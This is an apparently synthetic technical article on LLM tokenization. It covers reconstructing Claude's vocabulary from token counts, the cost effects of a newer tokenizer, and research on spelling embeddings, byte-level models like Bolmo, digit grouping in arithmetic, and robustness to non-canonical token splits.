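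The count for a message includes a fixed number of tokens for the wrapping around it, which the program calls the frame. For Opus 4.7 the frame is 11 tokens. The count for the message "the" is 12, so the word is one token and must have an entry in the vocabulary. Land calls such a test a witness. A fragment that occurs only inside words can't be sent alone, so it has to be tested in a longer string whose other parts have known token counts.

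With a list of entries in hand, the program counts a new text in three steps:

1. It normalises the text and rewrites it with markers for word boundaries and capitals.
2. It finds the smallest number of entries that cover the rewritten text from end to end, using byte tokens for any character that has no entry.
3. It adds the frame.

The second step is a standard left-to-right calculation. Let c(n) be the smallest number of tokens that covers the first n symbols, with c(0) = 0. Then c(n) is 1 plus the smallest c(m) among all earlier positions m for which a single token covers symbols m + 1 through n. The value of c at the last symbol is the count for the whole text.

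The documentation uses "hello, world" as its example. Below, ‹ marks the start of a word and › marks an end.

| | Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | ‹hello› / ,› / ‹world› | ‹h / ello› / ,› / ‹world› | ‹h / ello› / ,› / ‹world› |
| Tokens of text | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Frame | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total count | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two neighbouring markers stand for a space, as in Land and Meister's scheme, but Claude's tokenizer appears to use different markers for the start and end of a word.

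The totals are misleading for short messages. Between an old model and a new one, the text here grew from three tokens to four, but the frame shrank by one, so both totals are 10. The frame has little effect on the total for a long document.

### Counts do not fix the boundaries

The program displays ‹h / ello› because no other split of the word uses fewer tokens, and it breaks ties by choosing the split with the longest first token. The recovered list can't contain both ‹he and llo›, because that split would have won the tie. But if the list contains both a bare start marker and hello›, that split would also use two tokens and would lose the tie. So even for this word, the token count does not prove that the h is in a separate token from the other letters.

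Token counts alone can't show whether Claude groups digits from the left or the right. *ctok* groups them in threes from the right, so 12345 becomes 12 / 345. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit, sent two Claude models "I ate" followed by 1 to 40 digits. The token count rose at the 1st, 4th, 7th digit and so on up to the 40th, and the audit interprets this as grouping in threes from the left, which gives 123 / 45. Both groupings predict the same counts, since five digits need two groups from either end. But a model asked for the third digit would receive different input in each case, because that digit starts the second token in *ctok*'s split and ends the first token in the audit's.

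The audit does support other parts of the reconstruction. "3333 pears" has one more token than "3333pears", so a space next to a number is its own token, while a space between two words adds no tokens. A marker scheme that leaves digits unmarked would produce this pattern. The word "pears" is two tokens.

Counts also leave some doubt about normalisation, because two variants of the same text can have equal counts and still reach the model as different tokens. The program converts text to a standard Unicode form, in which an accented letter has a single code, and merges some kinds of quotation marks. If Claude's tokenizer does the same, the model can't tell those variants apart.

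### How good the reconstruction is

*ctok* contains 48,813 entries for the models from Claude 3 through Opus 4.6, and 15,283 for those from Opus 4.7 onward, fewer than a third as many. Land compared its counts with recorded answers from Anthropic's interface:

| Texts | Used to find entries? | Exact counts, older vocabulary | Exact counts, newer vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 350 languages | yes | 962,053 of 962,054 | 962,054 of 962,054 |
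| Declaration of Human Rights, 501 languages | yes, since August 2026 | 501 | 501 |
| Rosetta Code, main sample | yes | 1,741 of 1,741 | 1,741 of 1,741 |
| Rosetta Code, separate sample | no | 250 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
| MultiPL-E, 22 programming languages | no | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

The first three rows are weaker evidence because Land chose entries partly to fit those texts. The last two rows are a fair test, and the program made no errors on them. But they come from collections of computer code, so the table has no fresh sample of ordinary prose. Even with 272 of 272 documents correct, the true error rate could be about one document in a hundred.

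In about 2.3 million recorded texts for each vocabulary, the program never counted too few tokens. If the list contained an entry that Claude lacks, the program would sometimes do so, because it could build a text from fewer tokens than Claude uses. A missing entry has the opposite effect, since the program must then build the string from smaller pieces and count too many. The two vocabulary sizes are therefore best read as minimums, but any missing entries must be rare because the program counts so many texts in so many languages exactly.

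BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so it doesn't always produce the fewest possible tokens. If it learned b+c before a+b and c+d, it would split "abcd" into a / bc / d, although ab / cd uses only two tokens. A program that always finds the fewest possible tokens would undercount such strings. Since no undercounts appeared in millions of texts, Claude's tokenizer probably also finds the fewest possible tokens, or comes very close to it.

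### What the new tokenizer costs

Anthropic kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a text that takes more tokens costs more. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) counted the tokens in the Opus 4.7 system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model, under both tokenizers. The prompt took 5,039 tokens with Opus 4.6 and 7,335 with Opus 4.7, which is 1.46 times as many and well above the top of Anthropic's range. The larger frame accounts for only four of the 2,296 extra tokens. At list price, the cost of the prompt rose from 2.5 cents to 3.7 cents.

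This is only one document, and Anthropic's documentation warns that the increase depends on the content. But it shows that the figure can exceed 1.35.

An increase of 30 percent or more is larger than one would expect from the smaller vocabulary alone. Judging by Mittal and colleagues' English tokenizers, a cut from 48,813 entries to 15,283 should increase token counts by only about 10 percent. But their tokenizers served only English, while Claude's has to serve hundreds of languages, and English may have lost more than its share of entries. Someone could check this with the recovered lists.

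The effect on a user's bill is harder to work out, because Opus 4.7 also thinks longer at the higher effort settings. Anthropic reports that total token use still improved at every effort level on its internal coding evaluation. Users who paste in long documents don't get that saving. If the same text takes 30 percent more tokens, a context window of a million tokens holds as much text as about 770,000 tokens did before.

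There seem to be no published token counts for the same Chinese or Japanese text before and after the change. Chill 77 warns Chinese-speaking developers that the average may not apply to them, and gives a short script that counts a passage's tokens with an old model and a new one. The 15,283 entries are fewer than the 20,992 characters in Unicode's main Chinese block, so many of the rarer characters must be encoded as byte tokens.

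Serval's figures for Claude's fifth generation, which uses the new tokenizer, work out to about 97,000 tokens for the Chinese news sentences, roughly 45 percent more than the 67,000 or so that OpenAI's tokenizer needed. On the University of New Mexico's Chinese sentence, Claude's old tokenizer used 14 tokens to OpenAI's 12. One sentence is too little to measure the change, but it is consistent with the gap having widened.

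### Does Claude spell better now?

Apparently nobody has published a comparison of letter counting or spelling before and after the change. The smaller vocabulary could help or hurt, for the same reasons as any small vocabulary. Anthropic remarked on improved text processing but didn't mention letters.

Running the same spelling test on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the tokenizer was only one of the changes between them. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally and thinks more at higher effort. A model that takes "answer with only the number" literally won't spell the word out first, so its letter-counting score may fall. A model that thinks longer will probably spell the word out in its reasoning, so its score may rise. New training data and methods could also change the score.

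The usual test question also leaves no room for improvement, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which both have the old tokenizer, already had perfect scores in Halimeh and colleagues' test. A useful comparison would need harder items, or would have to stop the models from spelling the word out in the reply.

The cleanest experiment is to train two models on the same text in the same way, with different tokenizers. Only Anthropic could do that for Claude, but outsiders can change the tokens within one model. Zhang and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by putting separators between letters, a method they chose because it works on closed models. It measures how much hiding letters inside tokens hurts a given model, but not whether one tokenizer is better than another.

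The recovered vocabularies make a third test possible, which needs only token counts, not token boundaries. Between the two generations, some words, like "hello", went from one token to two, while others, like "world", stayed whole. If the tokenizer matters for spelling, accuracy should change by a different amount for the first group than for the second, while an improvement in general ability should raise accuracy for both. The groups would have to match in word length and frequency. Frequency matters because better training may help a model most with rare words, but it will be difficult to match because the words that were split are probably the rarer ones.

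## Models that read bytes or are told the spelling

If tokens cause letter errors by hiding the letters, a model that receives the letters should stop making those errors. Cosma and colleagues tested a version of this idea in an artificial language, and models learned letter skills much earlier with their character module. On ordinary text, researchers have tried adding the spelling to each token's embedding, varying how they split the training text, and replacing tokens with bytes. Each can improve letter skills, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from exposing the letters, because some of these models were also trained on letter tasks.

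### Adding the spelling to each embedding

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes the smallest change. The model keeps its tokens and gains 256 new embeddings, one for each possible byte. For every token t, it takes the first 16 bytes of the token's UTF-8 spelling, pads shorter tokens with null bytes, and combines the bytes' embeddings with the token's ordinary one:

e_chars(t) = (1/α) × [R₁(e(b₁)) + R₂(e(b₂)) + … + R₁₆(e(b₁₆))]

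e_bee(t) = ½ × [e_tok(t) + e_chars(t)]

Here e_tok(t) is the ordinary embedding and e(bᵢ) is the embedding of the token's i-th byte. Rᵢ rotates that embedding by an amount that depends on the position i, so the sum reflects the order of the letters. The constant α keeps the sum about as large as an ordinary embedding.

The token "berry" contributes b, e, r, r, y and eleven null bytes. The formula adds up their embeddings, so r is counted twice and the result differs from that of a token with a single r. The rotation mostly affects the first 64 to 128 numbers of each embedding (out of 1,536 in the largest model), so the doubled r remains in the rest.

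The researchers trained models of 44 to 816 million parameters with and without the change, on the same text in the same order, using GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 entries. In the largest pair, the change raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6 to 27.4 percent and at finding the letter in a given position from 10.3 to 16.2 percent. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the changed model answered 3. Neither model reversed any of 100 words correctly, because both kept writing the word forwards.

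These scores are low for models that have the letters in their input. Most letters in a short word occur once, so a model that always answered "1" would probably beat 27 percent, unless the test included many repeated or missing letters. Models this small evidently have trouble counting as well as spelling. The embeddings change only a model's input, which may explain why they didn't help it write words backwards.

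On ordinary text the gain was small but consistent. The largest model's test loss, its average error in predicting the next token, fell from 2.912 to 2.897, which means the typical probability it gave the correct token rose from about 5.44 to 5.52 percent. Across all sizes, the gain was equivalent to about 8 percent of the training computation. Most standard benchmark scores improved too, but some of them mean little because the models were so weak. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, both models scored about 23 percent, slightly below chance.

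To find out which part of the change mattered, the researchers trained the largest model again with parts of it removed or altered, a procedure called ablation:

| Version | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 2.912 |
| Spelling added | 2.897 |
| Spelling added without letter order | 2.899 |
| Spelling of a randomly chosen other token added | 2.901 |
| Only the first letter added | 2.907 |
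| The same extra numbers added to every token | 2.912 |
| Spelling only, no ordinary embedding | 2.915 |

(Lower is better.)

Giving each token the wrong spelling still kept about three-quarters of the improvement on ordinary text (0.011 of 0.015), so most of that gain can't come from knowing the right letters. The ablations cover only text prediction, so they don't show how the letter scores would have changed.

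The model in the last row built every embedding from the spelling alone and did almost as well as the ordinary model, despite having 154 million fewer parameters.

The advantage in predicting text held up when the researchers trained a smaller model on ten times as much data. They warn that it may still disappear in much larger models, which learn a lot of spelling without help.

### Splitting the training text in different ways

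Kaushal and Mahowald proposed that models learn spelling partly from text in which the same word is split into tokens in different ways, and random splits helped their simple word embeddings a little. *StochasTok* tests the idea on language models. It tokenizes the training text as usual, then picks a token at random and replaces it with two vocabulary entries that spell the same string, if such a pair exists. It repeats this step once for every ten tokens. If the vocabulary contains h, u, g, hu, ug and hug, the token "hug" can become h + ug or hu + g, and a later step can split "ug" into u + g.

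An older method, BPE-dropout, skips some merges at random. It can produce pieces that are not in the vocabulary, which makes it awkward to use on an existing model. *StochasTok* uses only pieces from the original vocabulary.

The researchers trained three versions of a 50-million-parameter model on web text, one with ordinary splits, one with BPE-dropout and one with their own random splits. They then fine-tuned each version on six kinds of multiple-choice question, for example which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's. The model trained on their random splits soon answered nearly every question correctly. The model with ordinary splits never reached high accuracy, and BPE-dropout gave only part of the benefit. The results were similar with a 275-million-parameter model and on the CUTE letter tasks. Random splits did not lower scores on standard language benchmarks.

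The fine-tuning and the tests used ordinary tokens, so the letters were just as hidden from the successful model as from the others. The models differed in what they had learned about their tokens.

The random-split model also seems to have learned something more general than a list of answers. The researchers trained one set of models only on questions about short substrings, at most half as long as the answer word, and tested them on longer ones. The random-split model was still nearly perfect, while the ordinary model's accuracy dropped sharply. The random-split model's internal representations of different splits of the same word became more alike from layer to layer, which did not happen in the ordinary model.

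Random splits can help after the main training too. After 30,000 steps on ordinary splits, the 50-million-parameter model learned to answer the letter questions almost perfectly in 2,000 more steps with random splits. The same amount of extra training on ordinary splits helped much less. Seven thousand extra steps with random splits also improved GPT-2 considerably.

Digits pose a related problem, because GPT-4o's tokenizer gives "2", "20", "200" and "201" the unrelated token IDs 17, 455, 1179 and 667. A small model trained with random splits learned to add multi-digit numbers almost perfectly, even on questions with a kind of split it had not trained on. Models trained with ordinary splits or BPE-dropout improved only slowly.

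All of this work is small-scale and in English. The letter questions gave the model four options to choose from, so they were easier than counting the r's in a word without any options.

### Grouping bytes to keep them affordable

A model that reads bytes has every letter in its input, but that input is at least four times as long as it would be in tokens, according to *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Designers reduce the computation by letting the model group the bytes itself, so that its large main network runs once per group. The Byte Latent Transformer (2024) uses a separate small language model to choose the groups, starting a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. H-Nets (2025) learn where to divide the text as part of their ordinary training.

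Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, from one of the developers of H-Nets, shows how an H-Net groups "The end of tokens", which is 17 bytes long with its spaces. The steps are these:

1. A small network reads the bytes in order and produces a list of numbers for each one, which also reflects the bytes before it.
2. The model compares each byte's list with the previous byte's. The score is ½ × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two lists after a learned transformation. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.
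3. Where the score passes a threshold, the model starts a new group. Here the groups are "The ", "end ", "of " and "tokens".
4. The model keeps one list of numbers per group and passes these four lists to the main network. A two-stage H-Net groups them once more first, into "The end of" and "tokens".
5. The model adds the main network's result for each group to the lists of the individual bytes, and another small network predicts the next byte from them.

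The main network does most of the computing, and in this example it handles four units, or two, instead of 17.

Cutting is a yes-or-no decision, which is hard to train because training works through small adjustments. H-Nets get around this by feeding the score into the later steps, so that training can raise or lower it after a wrong prediction.

In October 2026, Cartesia reported its own results with newer H-Nets. One-stage models were up to three to five times as efficient in training computation as Transformers that read tokens. A larger two-stage model outperformed a comparable open 3-billion-parameter model trained with ten times as much computation and data. If other groups get similar results, reading bytes would lower the cost of training instead of raising it.

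Those figures concern efficiency. Grouping bytes partly brings back the problem that reading bytes was meant to solve, because the main network again receives one embedding for several letters, much as in a token model. The letters are still easier to recover than in a token model, because the small networks on either side of the main one work on single bytes.

### Converting a token model to bytes

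Most research on byte models has trained them from scratch, which makes it expensive to keep up with the best token models. Minixhofer and colleagues instead converted existing token models, a process they call byteification, and published the method in *Nature* in October 2026. Converting a model takes less than one percent of the training normally needed, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from LMU Munich, one of the universities involved. The scores below come from the 2025 version of the work, which converted the open model Olmo 3 7B into Bolmo 7B.

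Bolmo keeps Olmo's main network but replaces the tokenizer and the tables that embed and score tokens with new parts. It groups bytes much as an H-Net does and is trained in two stages.

In stage 1, the main network stays frozen and the new parts learn to imitate the old ones. A boundary predictor learns to end groups of bytes where the tokenizer ended tokens, and it soon gets more than 99 percent of these boundaries right. The part that reads bytes learns to produce an embedding for each group that has the same effect as the token's old embedding. Minixhofer and colleagues measure this effect after the first four layers of the main network, which worked better than comparing the embeddings directly.

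The part that writes bytes learns to match the old model's probabilities. The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its bytes, so for " cat" the match is between

P(" cat") in the old model, and P(space) × P(c) × P(a) × P(t, end of group) in the new one.

The new model can write 512 symbols, because each of the 256 bytes has a second version that also ends the group.

In stage 2, the whole model trains on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, or about 173 billion bytes, and can start to use the information in the bytes.

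A tokenizer can use later letters to decide where a token ends. It may end a token after "flower" in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers", and a predictor that has read only as far as the r can't tell the two words apart. To imitate a tokenizer, Bolmo changes the earlier designs so that its predictor reads one byte ahead when it processes a prompt. In a test on a smaller model after stage 1, the average score on nine benchmarks was 55.6 with this extra byte and 42.5 when the predictor tried to mark the ends of tokens without it. The original token model scored 59.3.

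Bolmo still makes some use of the old vocabulary. It finds the longest vocabulary entry that ends at each byte and adds that entry's old embedding to the byte's own embedding. Minixhofer and colleagues say a larger byte-reading part would generally do as well without this.

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*. They first align the byte model with the token model's embeddings, then fine-tune it to output bytes.

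### Practice or bytes?

About 75 million tokens of Bolmo's training text, or 0.04 percent, were exercises in spelling out, reversing, swapping, deleting and substituting the letters of 150,000 English words, none of which appear in the CUTE test. To separate the effect of the training data from the effect of reading bytes, Minixhofer and colleagues also trained the original token model further on the same text, without converting it to read bytes.

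| Model | Reads | Letter tasks | Code | Maths | Science questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | tokens | 56.0 | 39.5 | 55.3 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, trained further | tokens | 71.0 | 37.8 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| Bolmo 7B | bytes | 75.1 | 40.7 | 48.9 | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| Byte Latent Transformer 7B | bytes | 49.3 | 31.6 | 15.7 | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | bytes | 47.9 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 62.1 | 71.3 |
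| EvaByte 6.5B | bytes | 47.3 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 54.0 | 41.4 |

(Average scores in percent. The letter column averages CUTE and *EXECUTE*, which also include some tasks on whole words.)

Bolmo scored 19.1 points higher on letter tasks than the token model it came from. Further training alone raised the token model's score by 15.0 points, so only 4.1 points, about a fifth of the gain, can be credited to reading bytes. The training exercises were all in English, but they also raised the token model's score on the multilingual *EXECUTE* from 55.1 to 69.2.

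Minixhofer and colleagues add that without such exercises, their byte models did not pick up letter skills in so short a training run. Results for Bolmo 1B, a smaller conversion, are consistent with this. The token-based model it was converted from scored 27.5 on CUTE. After stage 1, a converted model that read bytes but kept the original's main network scored 28.8. The finished Bolmo 1B, whose main network had trained on the exercises too, scored 60.0.

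The last three rows of the table also count against the idea that hidden letters are the main cause. All three models, trained on bytes from the start, did worse on letter tasks than the original Olmo 3. Among models with around a billion parameters, two H-Nets from 2025 scored 17.4 and 24.2 on CUTE, below the token model's 27.5, though the Byte Latent Transformer scored 37.6. Grouping bytes can't be the whole explanation for the low scores, because EvaByte doesn't group them. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that Olmo 3 made up for its hidden letters by training on much more text. They think the evidence shows that letter skills come with scale, and sooner in byte models.

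The byte models in *Byte Language Models*, by contrast, far outscored comparable token models on the CUTE letter tasks. It isn't clear why one set of byte models is nearly perfect and another is mediocre. They differ in design and training text, and nobody seems to have tested which difference matters.

Training a model on letter tasks without changing its tokenizer also has limits. In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean, with a program that generates any number of practice questions. They used it to train Qwen 2.5 14B by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training improved the model's scores on several tasks, but it still scored well below people. Native speakers averaged 89.2 percent, while the best model in the study, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, averaged 65.6 percent.

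Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to tokens that hide the structure of words. That can't explain one of the worst results, on a task where models had to reorder a sequence so that no item stayed next to an old neighbour. The task requires no knowledge of what is inside the items, yet o3 scored 31.6 percent and most models scored close to zero.

### Letter gains against everything else

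The effects on letter-level tasks were much larger than on other abilities. Spelling embeddings lowered the largest model's test loss by only half a percent, and random splits left standard benchmark scores about the same.

Bolmo improved on letter tasks and slightly on code, but it lost 6.4 points on maths. The token model given the same further training lost 5.5 points, so Bolmo's loss comes mostly from training further on a narrower mix of text. Bolmo is less than a point behind that model on maths, science and open questions, and 2.9 points ahead on code. The code result comes from tests that allow 16 attempts. On a single attempt, Bolmo usually did a little worse than the original model.

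Bolmo could also still benefit from later improvements to Olmo after the conversion. Minixhofer and colleagues added the changes that instruction training had made to Olmo's main network to the same part of Bolmo, with no further training. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for the instruction-trained token model.

### The price in computation

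Spelling embeddings add little to a model's size. In the largest model, the embeddings for the 256 byte values add about 393,000 parameters to 918 million. Each token's combined embedding is fixed after training, so a developer could calculate the whole table once and run the model at its usual speed. The researchers tested the change only in models trained from scratch.

Random splits make the training text up to 10 percent longer, because each split adds one token. They add no overhead after training, because the model then reads ordinary tokens.

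Bytes cost more when the model runs. Minixhofer and colleagues timed the converted 7B model and its original on the same chip, an Nvidia H100, with groups about as long as the original tokens:

| | Olmo 3 7B (tokens) | Bolmo 7B (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.30 billion | 7.63 billion |
| Writing speed | about 150 bytes per second | about 125 bytes per second |
| Time to read a prompt of 72,000 bytes | about 0.8 seconds | about 1 second |

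Bolmo writes about 17 percent more slowly than the token model, but with longer groups it would overtake it, at around 6.6 bytes per group. A token in its training text covers about 4.4 bytes. Longer groups gradually lower quality, but they don't need a larger vocabulary, so Bolmo always scores 512 entries. A token model needs a larger vocabulary to lengthen its tokens, and has to score more entries for each token it writes. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this cancelled the savings from longer tokens somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries.

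These timings are for one request at a time, which is how a model runs on a user's own device. Data centres process many requests together in a batch, which is harder with grouped bytes because the same number of groups can cover a different number of bytes in each text. Minixhofer and colleagues list this batching among the problems still to solve.

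## Whether tokenisation causes reasoning failures

Tokens hide individual letters from the model, so they could plausibly cause spelling mistakes. Some researchers also attribute failures at editing, arithmetic and general reasoning to the tokenizer. Their evidence varies a lot in quality, because a model that fails on a badly split text might have failed however the text was split.

### What would count as evidence

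The cleanest test keeps the model and the text the same and changes only how the text is split into tokens. This is possible because a vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same string. The tokenizer always picks the same one, but a researcher can give the model another. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) gives the example of "probable", which can be one token or prob + able. Both versions decode to the same bytes, so if the model's answer changes, the split must be responsible. Typos and rewordings can't isolate the effect of the split because they change the text too.

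If a model answers a question correctly with its usual tokens but wrongly with unfamiliar ones, it depends on familiar splits. This can't explain the mistakes users see, because their text reaches the model in the usual split. To show that the tokenizer causes those mistakes, a researcher has to find questions that the model gets wrong with the usual tokens and right with others. There must be more of these than chance would produce, since a model often changes its answer on a second attempt.

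A test that takes more compute is to train several models that differ only in their tokenizers. This avoids giving a trained model token sequences it never saw in training.

### Words replaced by themselves

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *Say Anything but This* that some of what looks like poor reasoning comes from the tokenizer. They bracketed 5 percent of the words in news articles of 100 to 600 words, leaving out very common ones, and told models to replace the bracketed words and change nothing else. They ran more than 11,000 replacements on open Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 270 million to 30 billion parameters.

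Sometimes the model repeated the old word, but with different tokens, so the token numbers changed and the text did not. Ayoobi and colleagues call these cases phantom edits and sort them into eight kinds:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The leading space | ␣February | February |
| The space becomes its own token | ␣Guy | ␣ + Guy |
| A line break replaces the space | ␣However | line break + However |
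| A whole word breaks up | unbelievable | un + bel + ievable |
| A name breaks up differently | Jub + ilee | J + ub + ilee |
| A prefix comes off | repaid | re + paid |
| An acronym breaks up | HIV | H + IV |
| A plural ending comes off | rights | right + s |

Phantom edits occurred in all four families and at every size. In Gemma 3 4B, 72.2 percent of them replaced a single token with another. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute these swaps mainly to vocabulary entries that differ only in a leading space. About 20 percent of phantom edits used more tokens than the original, and only 2.3 percent used fewer.

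The researchers then blocked the models from generating the tokens that had produced phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to between 0 and about 5 percent in every model, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models could already find replacements, but the tokenizer had caused them to mistake a new token for a new word.

A simpler explanation for many of these cases is that the model just copied the word. A word directly after a bracket has no space in front of it, while the same word in a plain sentence does, so the two can have different tokens. Copying the word without its brackets can therefore change the token even if the model attempts no edit. The blocking experiment doesn't rule this out, because the blocked tokens spell the original word, so blocking them pushes the model towards a different word whatever caused the copying.

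The experiment also never tests a model on the same text split into tokens in two different ways. Ayoobi and colleagues suggest this as a next step, to find out whether the split affects written reasoning and multi-step arithmetic. Others had already tried this on long sums.

### Long sums in groups of three

Arithmetic provides the best evidence that tokenisation can cause failures outside spelling. PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of one, two or three digits. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, because its pre-tokenisation rule scans in that direction, whereas people group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080.

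*Tokenization counts* illustrates the difference with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Sum | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, no column carries into another: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. When they are grouped from the left, the columns give 830 + 352 = 1182, 208 + 945 = 1153 and 0 + 6 = 6. Carrying the 1 from the middle column turns these into 1183, 153 and 6. These digits are correct, but the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, so the model has to write it as 118, 315 and 36. The second and third tokens of the answer each combine digits from two columns.

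If the answer had seven digits, the columns would line up from the left as well. *IGC* (2025) explains the general difficulty, which is that a digit's place value depends on the length of the whole number. The token 830 stands for 8,300,000 in this sum, but would stand for 83,000,000 if the number had one more digit.

*Tokenization counts* tested in 2024 how digit grouping affects addition, using the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Adding commas, which forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places gave similar results, which suggests that the models didn't improve just because commas are common in written numbers. Separators that grouped the digits from the left did not help, and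 neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, so the extra tokens weren't the reason for the improvement.

The errors are also consistent with the misaligned columns. When the answer was longer than both numbers, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 percent of the ungrouped sums right. In almost all of its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit begins the second token, and in the worked sum it comes from the column to its left. The number of carries made no clear difference.

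Adding commas changes the text slightly, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of tokenisation. *Broken Tokens?* kept the text the same and changed only the tokens that Llama 3.1 8B received. For addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers, it grouped the digits from the right. For three other tasks, it gave the model one token per character.

| Task | Usual tokens | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|
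| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |
| Choose the right description of a program | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Find words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |

(Percent correct.)

In all four tasks, the model did better with a split it had not been trained on than with its usual one, and the difference is large for sums. This is strong evidence that the usual tokens cause some of the errors, although the researchers chose tasks in which they expected the new split to help. The gain on programs is the most surprising, since the question was what the code does, not how it is spelled. The researchers suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to the spelling of the code.

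### Reading numbers and writing them

How a tokenizer splits numbers also affects how much a model has to work out at once. A model that writes 578 as one token must work out all three digits before writing any of them, while a model with single-digit tokens can work them out one at a time. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) treats these as fundamentally different tasks.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers, with the units digit first, and separately varied how the models read the numbers and how they wrote the answer.

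| | Writes single digits | Writes the whole number |
|---|---|---|
| Reads single digits | 100 | 98.9 |
| Reads whole numbers | 98.6 | 85.3 |

(Percent of sums correct, averaged over the five best checkpoints of each type.)

Baeumel and colleagues argue that the difference comes from how models write numbers. If a model writes a three-digit number as one token, training corrects it once for the whole number and gives no credit for getting two digits right. If it writes three tokens, training corrects each digit separately. Models that wrote numbers the same way learned in much the same way, however they read the numbers. Probes also found all three digits of the answer inside models about to write a whole number, but only the first digit inside models about to write single digits.

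The accuracy figures support this less clearly. Among the best checkpoints, the two mixed types did equally well, and only the models that used whole numbers on both sides fell behind. *Broken Tokens?* nearly doubled Llama's accuracy by regrouping the digits in the prompt, which suggests that input tokenisation also matters for longer numbers.

Differences in how models split numbers into tokens can distort comparisons between them if those differences change what the models learn. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different number tokens without pointing this out. Some differences that these papers attribute to reasoning may therefore come from the tokens, though the survey can't show how large that effect is.

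### Typos and unusual splits

An early test of reasoning beyond arithmetic used typing errors. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) altered questions from four benchmarks, including school maths problems and programming tasks. Adding, deleting and replacing characters lowered every model's scores, and had a larger effect than shuffling characters within words. Larger models did better on several of the study's other tests, but the problem remained.

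Chai and colleagues attribute the damage to tokenisation, because a small typo can change a word's tokens completely. But a typo also destroys information. If it replaces a digit in a maths problem, for example, the original answer is no longer right. The test can't separate the effect of the new tokens from that of the lost information.

*Broken Tokens?* measured the effect of changing only the tokenisation, by splitting English prompts at random or into single characters without changing the text. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) did the same in 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*.

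| Model | Text | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | English | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | English | 73.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | multilingual | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | multilingual | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | multilingual | 76.2 | 59.0 |

(Percent of the usual score that the model kept, averaged over 20 English benchmarks and six multilingual ones.)

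The English results are surprisingly good, given that the models never saw text in this form during training. *Broken Tokens?* attributes this to instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Before that stage, models given single characters produced garbled text with doubled letters, such as "I aam glade tio hear". The researchers' explanation is that both kinds of model treat the odd splits as misspellings. The untuned model continues in the same style, while the tuned model is answering someone else's message and so doesn't copy its mistakes.

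Models cope less well with random token splits outside English. On school maths problems, these splits lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 14 percent in English and by 27.5 percent on a multilingual set. Ghosh and Jyothi found that models were more sensitive to the splits in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces.

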